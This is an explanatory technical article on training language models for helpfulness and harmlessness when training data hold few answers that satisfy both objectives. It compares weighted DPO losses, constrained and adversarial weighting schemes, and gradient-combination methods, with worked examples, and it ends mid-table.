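# Conflicting training objectives when few examples satisfy them together

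## Conflicting objectives and the missing joint examples

Developers usually train a language model to meet several goals at once. An assistant, for example, should answer questions well and avoid helping anyone hurt themselves or others. Each goal is an *objective*, measured in training by its own loss, label or reward. Objectives conflict when training that improves the model on one makes it worse on another.

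One response to conflicting objectives is to adjust how much each one counts, such as by multiplying one loss by 0.7 and the other by 0.3. Another is to look in the data for *joint examples*, which are training examples whose answers do well on all the objectives at once. *Joint coverage* is the share of the training data, or of a model's output probability, that consists of joint examples. When joint coverage is close to zero, the data contain many examples that do well on one objective and almost none that do well on all of them.

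Some datasets have few joint examples because of how people collected them. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic collected two separate sets of conversations. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful reply at each step. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, so those conversations get worse as they go on, which Anthropic's researchers concede is "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". Anthropic didn't ask crowdworkers in either set to look for replies that were both helpful and harmless.

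### How preference training works

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from preference training, which uses *preference pairs*. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label for each objective that marks the better answer. Developers collect data in this form because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

A *reward model* turns the comparisons into scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score r and that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers fit the reward model to make the observed labels as likely as possible, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.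 They also subtract a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the *reference model*, the model from which preference training starts, because the reward model is accurate only for the kind of answer on which it was fitted.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. The penalised problem has an exact solution: multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this gives the reward of an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

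$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other answer, π_θ is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model. The loss falls as the gap in brackets grows, which happens when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the other answer does.

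With several objectives, the simplest extension computes this loss once for each objective and adds the results with weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, point out what happens when the labels disagree. The preferred answer in one loss is the rejected answer in the other, so the two losses push the same gap in opposite directions. (They write the losses as exact negatives of each other. Strictly it is only the directions of the gradients that are opposite, but the tug is real.)

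### A prompt with three answers

Suppose a user asks how much of a common medicine is a dangerous dose, and only three answers are possible. Each answer has a score from 0 to 1 on each of two objectives.

| Answer | Helpful | Harmless | Probability under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full figures without caution | 1 | 0 | 0.49995 |
| B: a refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.49995 |
| C: a careful and useful answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |

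The reference model produces A and B about equally often, so it averages almost exactly 0.5 on both objectives even though hardly any single answer is a compromise between them. Its joint coverage is one in 10,000. Rafailov and colleagues' standard recipe draws both answers in a pair from the reference model. Here, about half of the pairs would set A against B, and only one pair in 5,000 would contain C.

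A model is *Pareto optimal* if no available model is better on one objective and no worse on the rest, and the *Pareto front* is the set of scores that such models reach. The models that always give A, always give B and always give C are all Pareto optimal. The coin-tossing model is not, because always giving C scores 0.4 higher on each objective. But if C were unavailable, every mixture of A and B would be Pareto optimal, including the even coin toss. The strength of a claim that a training method has reached the front therefore depends on which answers the method could reach.

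### Three situations that look alike

When one score rises and another falls during training, the cause may be the prompt, the data or the model's size. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) identifies poorly aligned objectives and insufficient shared capacity as separate sources of interference between tasks. A lack of joint examples is another source, and it needs a different remedy from the other two.

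**Some prompts have no answer that satisfies both objectives.** *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to synthesise methamphetamine. It judges helpfulness by the quality, clarity and relevance of the information, regardless of harm, so a detailed recipe counts as both helpful and extremely harmful. No answer like C exists for that prompt, so no dataset could contain one. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) argues that developers should not trade one objective against another in such cases. A weighted sum lets extra helpfulness offset a breach of safety or privacy, and in some contexts no amount of helpfulness should. The paper accepts a single score only where the objectives are measurable, comparable on one scale, stable across contexts and legitimately tradeable. Elsewhere, the system needs a rule for which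 objective takes priority. This argument is conceptual, not experimental, but it seems right for the methamphetamine case.

The number of prompts in this group depends on what counts as helpful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) also gives credit for indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal that offers useful alternatives. By that measure, a good refusal of the methamphetamine request can score well on both objectives, and much of the conflict disappears. The gain comes partly from a better reply for the user and partly from the change in scoring.

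**A good answer exists, but the training data do not include it.** The medicine example is one such case, and Yuan and colleagues describe a real one. When a user asked for the electrical figures needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, OpenAI's o3, which had learned safety through refusals, supplied them. It refused when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously, so it gave both answer A and answer B to what was really one question. GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to the professional standards and offered a circuit template without numbers, which is roughly answer C.

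To get there, OpenAI added the middle course to the fine-tuning answers, then used a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety. On the medicine prompt, the reward is 0 for A and B and 0.81 for C. In a comparison that held the rest of the training constant, these changes made the model safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about as safe on the others. Because the comparison tested both changes together, it can't show how much each contributed to the gain.

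**The model is too small to meet both objectives.** In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) isolate this case with a mixture of regression tasks, each of which a small model can learn when trained on it alone. They prove that the best model of width N keeps the N features with the highest π × λ, where π is how often the task occurs and λ is how much the feature matters within it. Small models therefore use their width for the common tasks and do badly on the rare ones. Training for ten times as long did not help. In another experiment, they withheld a rare task for a fixed interval, for example 1,280 steps, before each showing. Narrow models learned the task each time it appeared but forgot it once training on the common tasks resumed, while wide models retained it. They also pretrained OLMo language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text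 with invented tasks mixed in, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

Anthropic's 2022 experiments are consistent with this account. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered small models' scores on tasks without worked examples but raised larger models' scores.

Gradient conflict appears to be a poor test of whether a model is too small. *PiKE* (2025) defines a conflict as a negative inner product between one task's gradient and the gradient of the total loss, so a step that lowers the total loss may raise that task's loss. It reports that these conflicts are common in vision models and small language models but rare in large-scale language-model training, where task gradients are mostly aligned or orthogonal. *Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) found the opposite trend among Swin image models. The smallest had markedly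 less conflict than the two larger ones, which did not necessarily perform worse. A better test is to train a larger model on the same data and check whether the trade-off remains.

Even that test gets murky when joint examples are rare and not wholly absent. Rare joint examples amount to a rare task, and on Huang and colleagues' account a larger model has a better chance of retaining a rare task. One of the hard cases in their regression experiments made up 0.25% of the observations; C, at 0.01%, is 25 times rarer. With no joint examples at all, π is zero and so is the product, and extra width buys nothing. (Their tasks share no features by construction, so the theorem is silent on whether a language model could piece C together from answers that resemble A and B.)

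### How often objectives disagree in public data

A *conflicting pair* is a preference pair on which at least two objectives favour different answers. Li and colleagues counted these pairs in two public datasets. In BeaverTails, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives, 53.83% of the pairs conflict. In HelpSteer, the share is 11.86% with three objectives, 15.89% with four and 17.94% with five. In their experiments, models trained on a larger share of conflicting pairs did worse.

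The BeaverTails conflict rate of 53.83% is only slightly above the 50% expected from two unrelated labels. Li and colleagues take it as a sign of strong conflict, but it describes two objectives that are close to unrelated in this dataset, with a slight tendency to conflict. Labelling errors also affect the figure. In the larger of the two BeaverTails releases, crowdworkers agreed on only 62.39% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons. If errors on the two rankings are independent, they pull the measured rate towards 50%, so the true rate could be well above it.

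Ji and colleagues started from red-teaming questions, which people had written to draw out bad behaviour, and sampled the answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model with weak safety training. There is little reason to expect the same rate in everyday conversation.

*HelpSteer* (2023) describes a dataset whose annotators rated answers on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Counting more objectives can raise the share of conflicting pairs but not lower it, because a single dissenting label is enough for a conflict. Five unrelated labels would conflict on about 94% of pairs, so a figure of 17.94% means that these attributes mostly agree. Ratings also allow ties, and counting ties as agreement gives a lower figure than leaving them out. For their own training set, Li and colleagues dropped every pair with a tie on correctness or verbosity. After they also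 applied a limit on length, 970 pairs remained.

*Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies a related test, calling a pair *reward-consistent* if the preferred answer scores higher on every objective. In HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, Xu and colleagues find that 60% of pairs fail this test for helpfulness and harmlessness. The newer dataset isn't necessarily several times more conflicted than the older one, because the objectives differ. Li and colleagues compared human ratings of several aspects of quality, whereas Xu and colleagues took their harmlessness scores from a model they had trained on another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. Such a model will score one answer above the other even when both are perfectly safe. On those pairs, its ranking may contradict the helpfulness label about half the time by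 chance, so some of the 60% is probably disagreement that doesn't matter.

### Why a conflict count does not measure joint coverage

All of these figures come from comparisons, which don't measure whether either answer is good. Suppose two answers to the medicine question score (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3). The second scores higher on both objectives, so the pair is reward-consistent, but neither answer is worth imitating. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a pair can pass their test even when both answers score low on every objective.

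In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset closely related to BeaverTails. It classed 82.2% of the "chosen" answers as unsafe, because "chosen" meant only the safer of the two. The exact figure is doubtful, since Ji and colleagues' crowdworkers marked 55.36% of the answers in the larger BeaverTails release as unsafe, and the safer of two answers should be unsafe less often than the average one. A stricter judge might account for part of the difference. Either way, being chosen as the safer answer in this data is weak evidence that an answer is safe.

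The count can also mislead in the other direction, because a conflicting pair may contain a joint example. On the medicine prompt, A is slightly more helpful than C and B is slightly more harmless than C, so C conflicts with both. Every pair of different answers on that prompt is therefore a conflicting pair, including the few that contain C, the one answer worth learning. Li and colleagues require a new answer to beat both members of the original pair on every objective, so C would also fail their standard.

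BeaverTails may combine frequent conflict with a decent number of joint examples. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that a classifier labelled only 19% of the dataset's harmless answers as unhelpful. Combined with Ji and colleagues' figure of 44.64% safe answers, that would make roughly 36% of all answers joint examples, even though more than half of the pairs conflict. This estimate is rough, because *Beyond the Safety Bundle* gives the harmless share as 55%, which looks like Ji and colleagues' safe and unsafe shares swapped, and because an answer that isn't labelled unhelpful may not be very helpful. Still, the conflict count alone is not enough to conclude that joint answers are scarce in BeaverTails.

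Measuring joint coverage properly requires an absolute score for each answer on each objective. *HelpSteer2* (2024) scores helpfulness and correctness from 0 to 4, where 3 means "mostly helpful" or mostly correct, so one could count the answers that score at least 3 on both. BeaverTails has an absolute label for safety but only a ranking for helpfulness, so measuring joint coverage there requires a classifier.

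Suppose a developer has done the count and found, as with the medicine prompt, thousands of answers like A, thousands like B, and one or none like C. *Reweighting* means changing how much each objective, example or gradient counts in training without changing the examples. It is the easiest thing to try because it needs no new answers or labels. Can reweighting get the model to produce C, or does it only change how often the model gives A and B?

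## What fixed weights on the objectives can reach

The simplest way to train for two objectives at once is to give one loss a weight w and the other 1 − w, then minimise the total. Replacing several losses or rewards with one weighted sum is called *linear scalarization*. On the medicine prompt, nearly every pair of different answers consists of A (the full figures) and B (the refusal), so the effect of w depends mostly on how it affects that pair.

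### One conflicting pair

Helpfulness favours A and harmlessness favours B. Let z be the gap inside the DPO loss, which is β times the difference between A's log-ratio and B's. With weight w on helpfulness, the combined loss is

$$L(z) = -w\log\sigma(z) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-z)$$

The slope of this loss is σ(z) − w, so it has a single minimum, at σ(z) = w. Written as probabilities, the minimum is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

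The weight sets the odds of A against B. At w = 0.5 the last factor is 1, so training preserves the reference model's balance, which here is an even split. At w = 0.7 and β = 1, the odds become 7 to 3. With β = 0.1, the same weight gives odds of about 4,800 to 1, and even w = 0.6 gives A 98% of the time. A developer who tries weights in steps of 0.1 would therefore get almost all A above 0.5, an even split at 0.5, and almost all B below it, at least if training reaches the minimum.

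Suppose the model has one adjustable number, or logit, for each answer. The logit for C, the careful and useful answer, does not appear in z, so its gradient is exactly zero. C can still lose probability because the three probabilities must sum to one. Gradient descent raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount, but A gains more probability than B loses, and the difference comes from C. At w = 0.7 and β = 0.1, C falls from one in 10,000 to about three in a million. In a real network the answers share parameters, so C's probability may rise or fall as A's and B's change, but no term in the loss pushes it in either direction.

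Both losses are positive, and they differ by exactly z. Their gradients, −σ(−z) and σ(z), have equal sizes only at z = 0, so each choice of weights has its own value of z at which training settles. Li and colleagues write the losses as exact negatives of each other. If they were, equal weights would cancel them completely, and any other weights would drive the model all the way to one answer.

When the objectives agree on a pair, the two losses are identical and w drops out, so the weights matter only for conflicting pairs. In Li and colleagues' controlled experiments, cutting the share of conflicting pairs raised the scores but narrowed the range of trade-offs that different weights produced. They suspect that the data had become less versatile. A simpler explanation may be that the weights affected fewer pairs.

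### Labels discard the size of a difference

At w = 0.5, the rare pairs that contain C do not make the model more likely to choose it. A beats C on helpfulness by 0.1 and C beats A on harmlessness by 0.9, but each label records only the winner, so the two labels cancel. The balance between A and C therefore doesn't change, and neither does the balance between B and C. The equal-weight minimum is still the reference model, including its coin toss.

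This assumes that labelers always choose the better answer. If many people label each pair and sometimes disagree on close calls, their labels preserve some of the lost information. Under the preference model that DPO assumes, 52% of people would prefer A to C for helpfulness, but only 29% would prefer A for harmlessness. With equal weights, the loss is then lowest at σ(z) = 0.41, so C gains probability relative to A.

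Weighting rewards instead of labels avoids the problem. C's weighted reward is 0.9 whatever the weight, while A's is w and B's is 1 − w, so C ranks first for every w between 0.1 and 0.9. (Whether training can then reach C is a separate matter, since the reference model almost never produces it.)

Multi-objective DPO, or MODPO, keeps some of this information without running reinforcement learning. In Li and colleagues' description, it trains reward models for all objectives but one, then runs DPO on the last objective with the weighted differences in the other rewards as a margin. For two objectives, carrying the weighted reward through the DPO algebra gives the loss

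$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\Delta-(1-w)\,m}{w}\right)$$

where Δ is the usual DPO gap between the answer labelled more helpful and the other one, and m is the difference in their harmlessness rewards. If the helpfulness labels follow the assumed preference model, the minimum is at Δ = wg + (1 − w)m, where g is the difference in helpfulness. For A against B at equal weights, g is 1 and m is −1, so Δ is zero and the coin toss survives. For A against C, Δ is −0.4 and probability moves to C. Unlike a sum of label losses, this minimum depends on how much safer C is and how little helpfulness it gives up.

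### Compromises that no weight selects

Weighted sums have another limit, which has nothing to do with labels. Suppose a developer can choose among three models with these losses:

| Model | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Equal-weight sum | Equal-weight maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

All three models are Pareto optimal, but the third never has the lowest weighted sum, whatever the value of w. The sums are 1 − w, w and 0.6, and the smaller of the first two never exceeds 0.5. *Tchebycheff scalarization* minimises the larger of the two weighted losses instead of their sum, so it selects the third model whenever w is between 0.375 and 0.625.

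The third model is Pareto optimal only because the developer has to pick a single model. Choosing between the first two by coin toss gives average losses of (0.5, 0.5), which are lower than the third model's on both objectives. If such mixtures are allowed, the third model is no longer on the Pareto front, and minimizing the weighted sum misses no Pareto optimal option. Language models already sample their answers at random, so they can easily mix behaviors in this way.

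Average loss can be the wrong measure, however. If loss 2 measures harm, tossing a coin between the first two models gives half of all users the most harmful behaviour available, and a developer may reasonably prefer the third model. OpenAI's safe-completion reward multiplies each answer's helpfulness by its safety before averaging. If each score is one minus the loss, the third model gets a reward of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 under that rule, while every mixture of the first two gets zero.

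A weighted sum can reach C, whose losses are (0.1, 0.1), because in this example any model with both losses below 0.5 wins at equal weights. The shape of the front can make a weighted sum miss a mediocre compromise, but not a model that does very well on both objectives.

### When a narrow model has to share

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proves that similar gaps arise in a simple kind of network. The network learns k regression tasks on the same inputs. Its first layer compresses each input to q numbers that all the tasks share, and each task then makes its own linear prediction from them. If q is at least k, every task can reach its best loss at once, and training with any positive weights leads to that solution. If q is smaller, improving one task's loss can worsen another's. The proofs cover the smallest and largest values of q in this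 second case, 1 and k − 1.

With q = 1, the model in effect picks one direction, and each task's gain is the squared overlap between that direction and the task's best linear prediction. The overlap's sign doesn't matter because each task's own weight can flip the sign of the shared number. As a result, the set of achievable gains consists of 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. A balanced solution can lie in a valley where these surfaces meet, and no weighted sum of the gains has its maximum there.

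Hu and colleagues give an exact condition for fixed weights to reach the whole front. With q = 1, the condition is that the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two have a negative inner product. With q = k − 1, the inverse of the matrix of inner products has to pass the same test. The condition is always sufficient. They prove it is also necessary by assuming that the front is connected and that the critical meeting point is not on its edge, though for three tasks they need neither assumption.

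Two tasks always pass because flipping one sign is enough, so fixed weights can reach every trade-off between two objectives in this setting. Three tasks fail when one or all three of their pairwise inner products are negative and none is zero. For k tasks whose predictions are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero, Hu and colleagues put the probability of passing at 2^(−O(k²)), which shrinks very fast as k grows.

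Suppose three tasks have best predictions of length 1 with pairwise inner products of −0.2. A model with q = 1 can gain 0.36 on every task, for a total of 1.08. Equal weights instead favour models with a total gain of 1.2, such as 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and no other weights select the balanced model either. Choosing at random among the three such models, each with a different task at 0, gives an average gain of 0.4 on each task, more than the balanced model's 0.36. Hu and colleagues propose this remedy, using a network that picks one of its component networks at random and can therefore reach any weighted average of their losses. With such mixtures available, every point on the front is optimal for some choice of weights.

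They also tested the theory on three torque-prediction tasks that fail the condition, taken from the robotics dataset SARCOS. They fitted 100,000 models with q = 1, each with random weights on the objectives. The solutions clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, doing well on one or two tasks and leaving much of the centre empty. Two methods that recompute the balance between tasks from the gradients at every step reached the centre.

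Every input in this setup has a correct label for every task, so joint coverage is complete. The conflict comes entirely from the narrow shared layer, so the theorem is about models that are too small and doesn't explain a large model's failure to produce C. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, add a qualification for language models. Weighted sums reach only the *supported* points of the front, those that are best for some set of weights. These make up the whole front if the available models include all mixtures of one another, which is an idealisation for any single network.

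### Setting a floor instead of a weight

A developer may find it easier to ask for the most helpful model above some level of safety than to justify a weight of 0.7. In the three-model example, minimising loss 1 while keeping loss 2 at or below 0.6 selects the third model, which no weighted sum of the two losses could select.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a training method, MOPO. The method maximises the chance that the model's answer beats a comparison answer on a primary objective, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It also requires the chance of winning on each secondary objective to stay above a floor. With one secondary objective, the solution gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp((p + λq)/τ), where p and q are the answer's chances of winning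 on the primary and secondary objectives and τ is the strength of the penalty. The multiplier λ rises while the model's chance of winning on the secondary objective is below the floor and falls while it is above.

For any fixed λ, this is again a weighted sum. MOPO optimises over all probability distributions on answers, which makes the problem concave, so if the model can meet the floor, some fixed weight would give the same solution. With MOPO, the developer doesn't have to search for that weight. In practice, MOPO periodically resets the floor to a fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved, and replaces the reference model at the same time.

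In one small test with three possible actions, the first and third each beat the second on both objectives but conflicted with each other. MOPO gave the first and third equal probability, reproducing the coin toss.

In a toy experiment, Agnihotri and colleagues compare DPO on four datasets. The input x and answer y are numbers between 0 and 1, and random preference labels are generated from two reward functions. One dataset uses labels from the first reward, one from the second, and one from a weighted sum of the two. The fourth keeps only the *jointly preferred* pairs, on which the two separate labels agree. They report that DPO missed large parts of the Pareto front on every dataset, while MOPO and direct maximisation of one reward with a floor on the other both came close to it. They attribute DPO's failure on the jointly preferred dataset to discarding every pair with a real trade-off.

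That explanation doesn't quite fit the labelling method. If the two labels are independent draws and the rewards favour y over y′ by a and b, both labels pick y with probability σ(a)σ(b) and both pick y′ with probability σ(−a)σ(−b). When the labels agree, they therefore pick y with probability σ(a + b). The sum of the two rewards would give the same probability, so keeping only the agreed pairs weights the objectives equally. The dataset misses most of the front because it encodes only this one trade-off.

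The two pairs of reward functions in the experiment also behave very differently:

- **Set A** has rewards e^x + √y − y and −sin x − y². Both are concave in y, so the best y moves smoothly from 0 to 0.25 as the weight changes, and a sweep over weights would trace the whole front. Missing most of it with one weight is no evidence against weights.
- **Set B** has rewards (x + y)² and log((1 + x)/(1 + y)). The first always favours the larger y and the second the smaller, so the labels agree only by chance. Both rewards are convex in y, so a weighted sum always picks y = 0 or y = 1, and a floor can pick a value in between. But giving 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise beats always giving t, on both average rewards, just as the coin toss beat the third model.

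Training on jointly preferred pairs worked better with real preference data. Agnihotri and colleagues trained five language models on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and scored them with reward models. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO on the jointly preferred pairs scored 0.31 for helpfulness and 0.30 for harmlessness, close to MODPO's 0.32 and 0.33 but well below MOPO's 0.48 and 0.46. On the other four models, its scores ranged from equal to MODPO's to about 0.09 lower.

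With three objectives on Zephyr-7B, training on the jointly preferred pairs scored 0.18 for helpfulness, 0.09 for humour and 0.11 for harmlessness. MODPO scored lower on all three, and MOPO reached 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17. Training on helpfulness alone reached 0.76 but pushed the other two scores below zero. The jointly preferred pairs therefore help with every objective, but not by much. Some of MOPO's lead may come from its moving reference model, which lets the trained model move further from its starting point than ordinary DPO does.

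### Letting an adversary pick the weights

Users want different trade-offs, and training a separate model for each set of weights takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues train one model, MAESTRO, that takes the weights from its prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The reward is the sum of the scores on each objective, weighted as the prompt specifies. The developer must then choose which weights to train on.

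The best way to sample weights depends on the objectives. Sampling mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it collapsed the range of trade-offs, and sampling near the extremes recovered it. Lee and colleagues therefore start with a uniform distribution of weights and let it change during training. In each round, the system draws a small batch of prompts with weights attached, scores the model's answers, and shifts the distribution towards weights with low returns. It then draws a larger batch from the new distribution and updates the model by reinforcement learning. Keeping a spread of weights, instead of always taking the single worst one, prevents abrupt changes in the training target.

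The experiments started from Llama-2-7B and compared MAESTRO with several other methods. Of those other methods, Bone Soups, which merges separately trained models, scored best on hypervolume and worst return. Hypervolume measures how much of the score space a method's front dominates, and worst return is the weighted reward at the weight where the model performs worst. The figures are averages over five runs.

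| Data and objectives | Hypervolume: MAESTRO | Hypervolume: Bone Soups | Worst return: MAESTRO | Worst return: Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, harmless and helpful | 10.59 | 9.48 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| BeaverTails, humorous and helpful | 8.87 | 6.98 | 1.08 | 0.67 |
| Reddit summaries, good summary and faithful | 1.48 | 1.47 | −0.28 | −0.18 |

MAESTRO's gains on BeaverTails are large, but on summaries the hypervolumes are indistinguishable and its worst return is lower. Training on BeaverTails took 8.95 GPU hours, against 18.5 to 20.4 for the faster alternatives and 102 for eleven separate models. MAESTRO still led when Lee and colleagues rescored the answers to the harmlessness and helpfulness prompts with reward models not used in training.

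Replacing the adversary with fixed distributions shows how much the adversary contributes. On Anthropic's conversations, it helped modestly when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, and a great deal when they were humour and helpfulness. However, the comparison covers only three fixed distributions.

The return at a given weight can be low because no answer scores higher there, even if the model needs no more practice. If A and B were the only answers to the medicine prompt, the best possible return would be 1 with all the weight on either objective and 0.5 at equal weights. The adversary would keep choosing equal weights, where the model has nothing more to learn.

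Changing the weights can also have little effect. When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers at every weight, and even separate models for each weight varied only slightly. The two reward models ordered 44% of answer pairs the same way, about as often as unrelated scores would. On BeaverTails, the reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on only 26% of pairs, which implies far more conflict than the 54% that Li and colleagues counted in the human labels. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because both the answers and the judges differ.

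Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce MO-ODPO, an earlier method that puts the weights in the prompt and uses DPO to train the model to prefer whichever of two sampled answers has the higher weighted reward. On Llama-2-7B, its trade-offs stayed within a narrow range. The loss depends only on which answer ranks higher, so changing the weights has no effect unless the model already produces pairs that different weights would rank differently. The original work used a larger model and did report a spread of trade-offs.

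Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, MAESTRO's model gave a plain list when all the weight was on helpfulness and refused when it was all on harmlessness. At equal weights, it gave the list with advice to check local laws and get a licence, an answer that looks a lot like C. Llama-2-7B could presumably write that kind of answer before MAESTRO's training began, so reinforcement learning had something to reward.

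## Combining gradients instead of fixing weights

A fixed weight stays the same however training goes. Another family of methods computes each objective's gradient at every step and works out a new mixture from them. Two gradients *conflict* when their inner product is negative. A small step of size η against the gradient g₁ changes loss 2 by about −η g₁·g₂, so a negative product means that lowering loss 1 raises loss 2. (Unlike *PiKE*'s measure, this one compares the tasks' gradients with each other.)

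### Three update rules

In the formulas below, gᵢ is the gradient of loss i, and training moves the parameters a small distance against the direction d. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, takes the shortest vector among all the weighted averages of the gradients:

$$d=\sum_i \alpha_i g_i,\qquad \alpha=\arg\min_{\alpha_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\alpha_i=1}\Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2$$

With two objectives, the weighted averages of the gradients form the line segment between them (their convex hull), and d is the point on that segment closest to zero. The inner product of d with each gradient is at least ‖d‖², so if d is nonzero, a small enough step along −d lowers every loss. If d is zero, the model is at a *Pareto-critical* point, where no direction lowers all the losses to first order.

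PCGrad, the method of *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), edits only the gradients that conflict. It removes from each one the part that points against the other:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j\qquad\text{if } g_i\cdot g_j<0$$

It then adds or averages the results.

MGDA and PCGrad can both stop at any Pareto-critical point, so the outcome depends on where training began. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, propose CAGrad, which stays close to the average gradient g₀:

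$$\max_d\ \min_i\ g_i\cdot d\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|$$

CAGrad restricts the update to directions within a certain distance of the average gradient, set by a constant c, and picks the one that maximizes the smallest improvement across the losses. Setting c to 0 gives ordinary gradient descent, and a very large c gives MGDA's direction. Liu and colleagues prove that the method converges to a stationary point of the average loss when c is below 1.

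All three rules reweight the objectives. As Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, each rule returns a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, with coefficients that depend only on the inner products between those gradients. The weights change from step to step, but the gradients still come from the same examples.

### One conflicting pair

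Take a pair that sets A, the full figures, against B, the refusal. As before, z is the gap inside the DPO loss. The two gradients are

$$g_{\text{help}}=-\sigma(-z)\,\nabla z,\qquad g_{\text{harm}}=\sigma(z)\,\nabla z$$

where ∇z is the gradient of the gap with respect to all the model's parameters. Both are multiples of the same vector, so they lie on one line and point opposite ways. This is true of a network of any size.

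MGDA puts weight σ(z) on helpfulness and σ(−z) on harmlessness, so the two terms cancel and d is zero. PCGrad also returns zero, because the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Neither method changes the model, whatever the current odds of A against B.

CAGrad does move, but only by the shortest step its constraint allows. It maximizes the improvement of whichever objective does worst, and here a step in either direction along the line hurts one of them. The average gradient is g₀ = (σ(z) − ½)∇z, and the shortest allowed step is (1 − c)g₀. With c = 0.4, CAGrad takes 60% of the ordinary step and moves toward the same point as equal fixed weights, σ(z) = ½.

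None of these updates points towards C, the careful and useful answer. In the model with one logit per answer, C's entry is zero in both gradients, so it is also zero in every combination of them.

### Why a batch gives the methods more to work with

DPO training starts at the reference model, where every gap is zero. Let u be the sum of the gap gradients over the pairs on which the objectives agree. Let v be the same sum over the conflicting pairs, with each gap taken in the direction that helpfulness favours. Up to a constant, the gradients at the start are

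$$g_{\text{help}}=-\tfrac12(u+v),\qquad g_{\text{harm}}=-\tfrac12(u-v)$$

The inner product of the two gradients is (‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)/4, so they conflict exactly when v is longer than u. If the objectives disagree on every pair, u is zero and the gradients are opposites. MGDA and PCGrad then never move the model away from the reference model, however many prompts the batch contains. If the objectives agree on some pairs but the gradients still conflict, MGDA follows u with its component along v removed, while equal fixed weights follow u itself. With both methods, the model then learns from the pairs on which the objectives agree.

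Later in training the gaps are no longer zero, and even a batch of conflicting pairs can have a direction that helps both objectives. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two prompts. With the responses relabelled to match the medicine prompt, each prompt has a full answer and a refusal, and the objectives disagree on both. The model gives the full answer 50% of the time on one prompt and 38% on the other, or (0, −0.5) in log-odds. With β = 4 and a uniform reference model, the helpfulness gradient is (−1, −1.76) and the harmlessness gradient is (1, 0.24), so their inner product is −1.42.

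The next table shows the result of applying each rule to these gradients. The last two columns give the rate at which each loss falls, so a negative number means the loss rises.

| Rule | Direction d | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (0, −0.76) | 1.34 | −0.18 |
| MGDA | (0.38, −0.38) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
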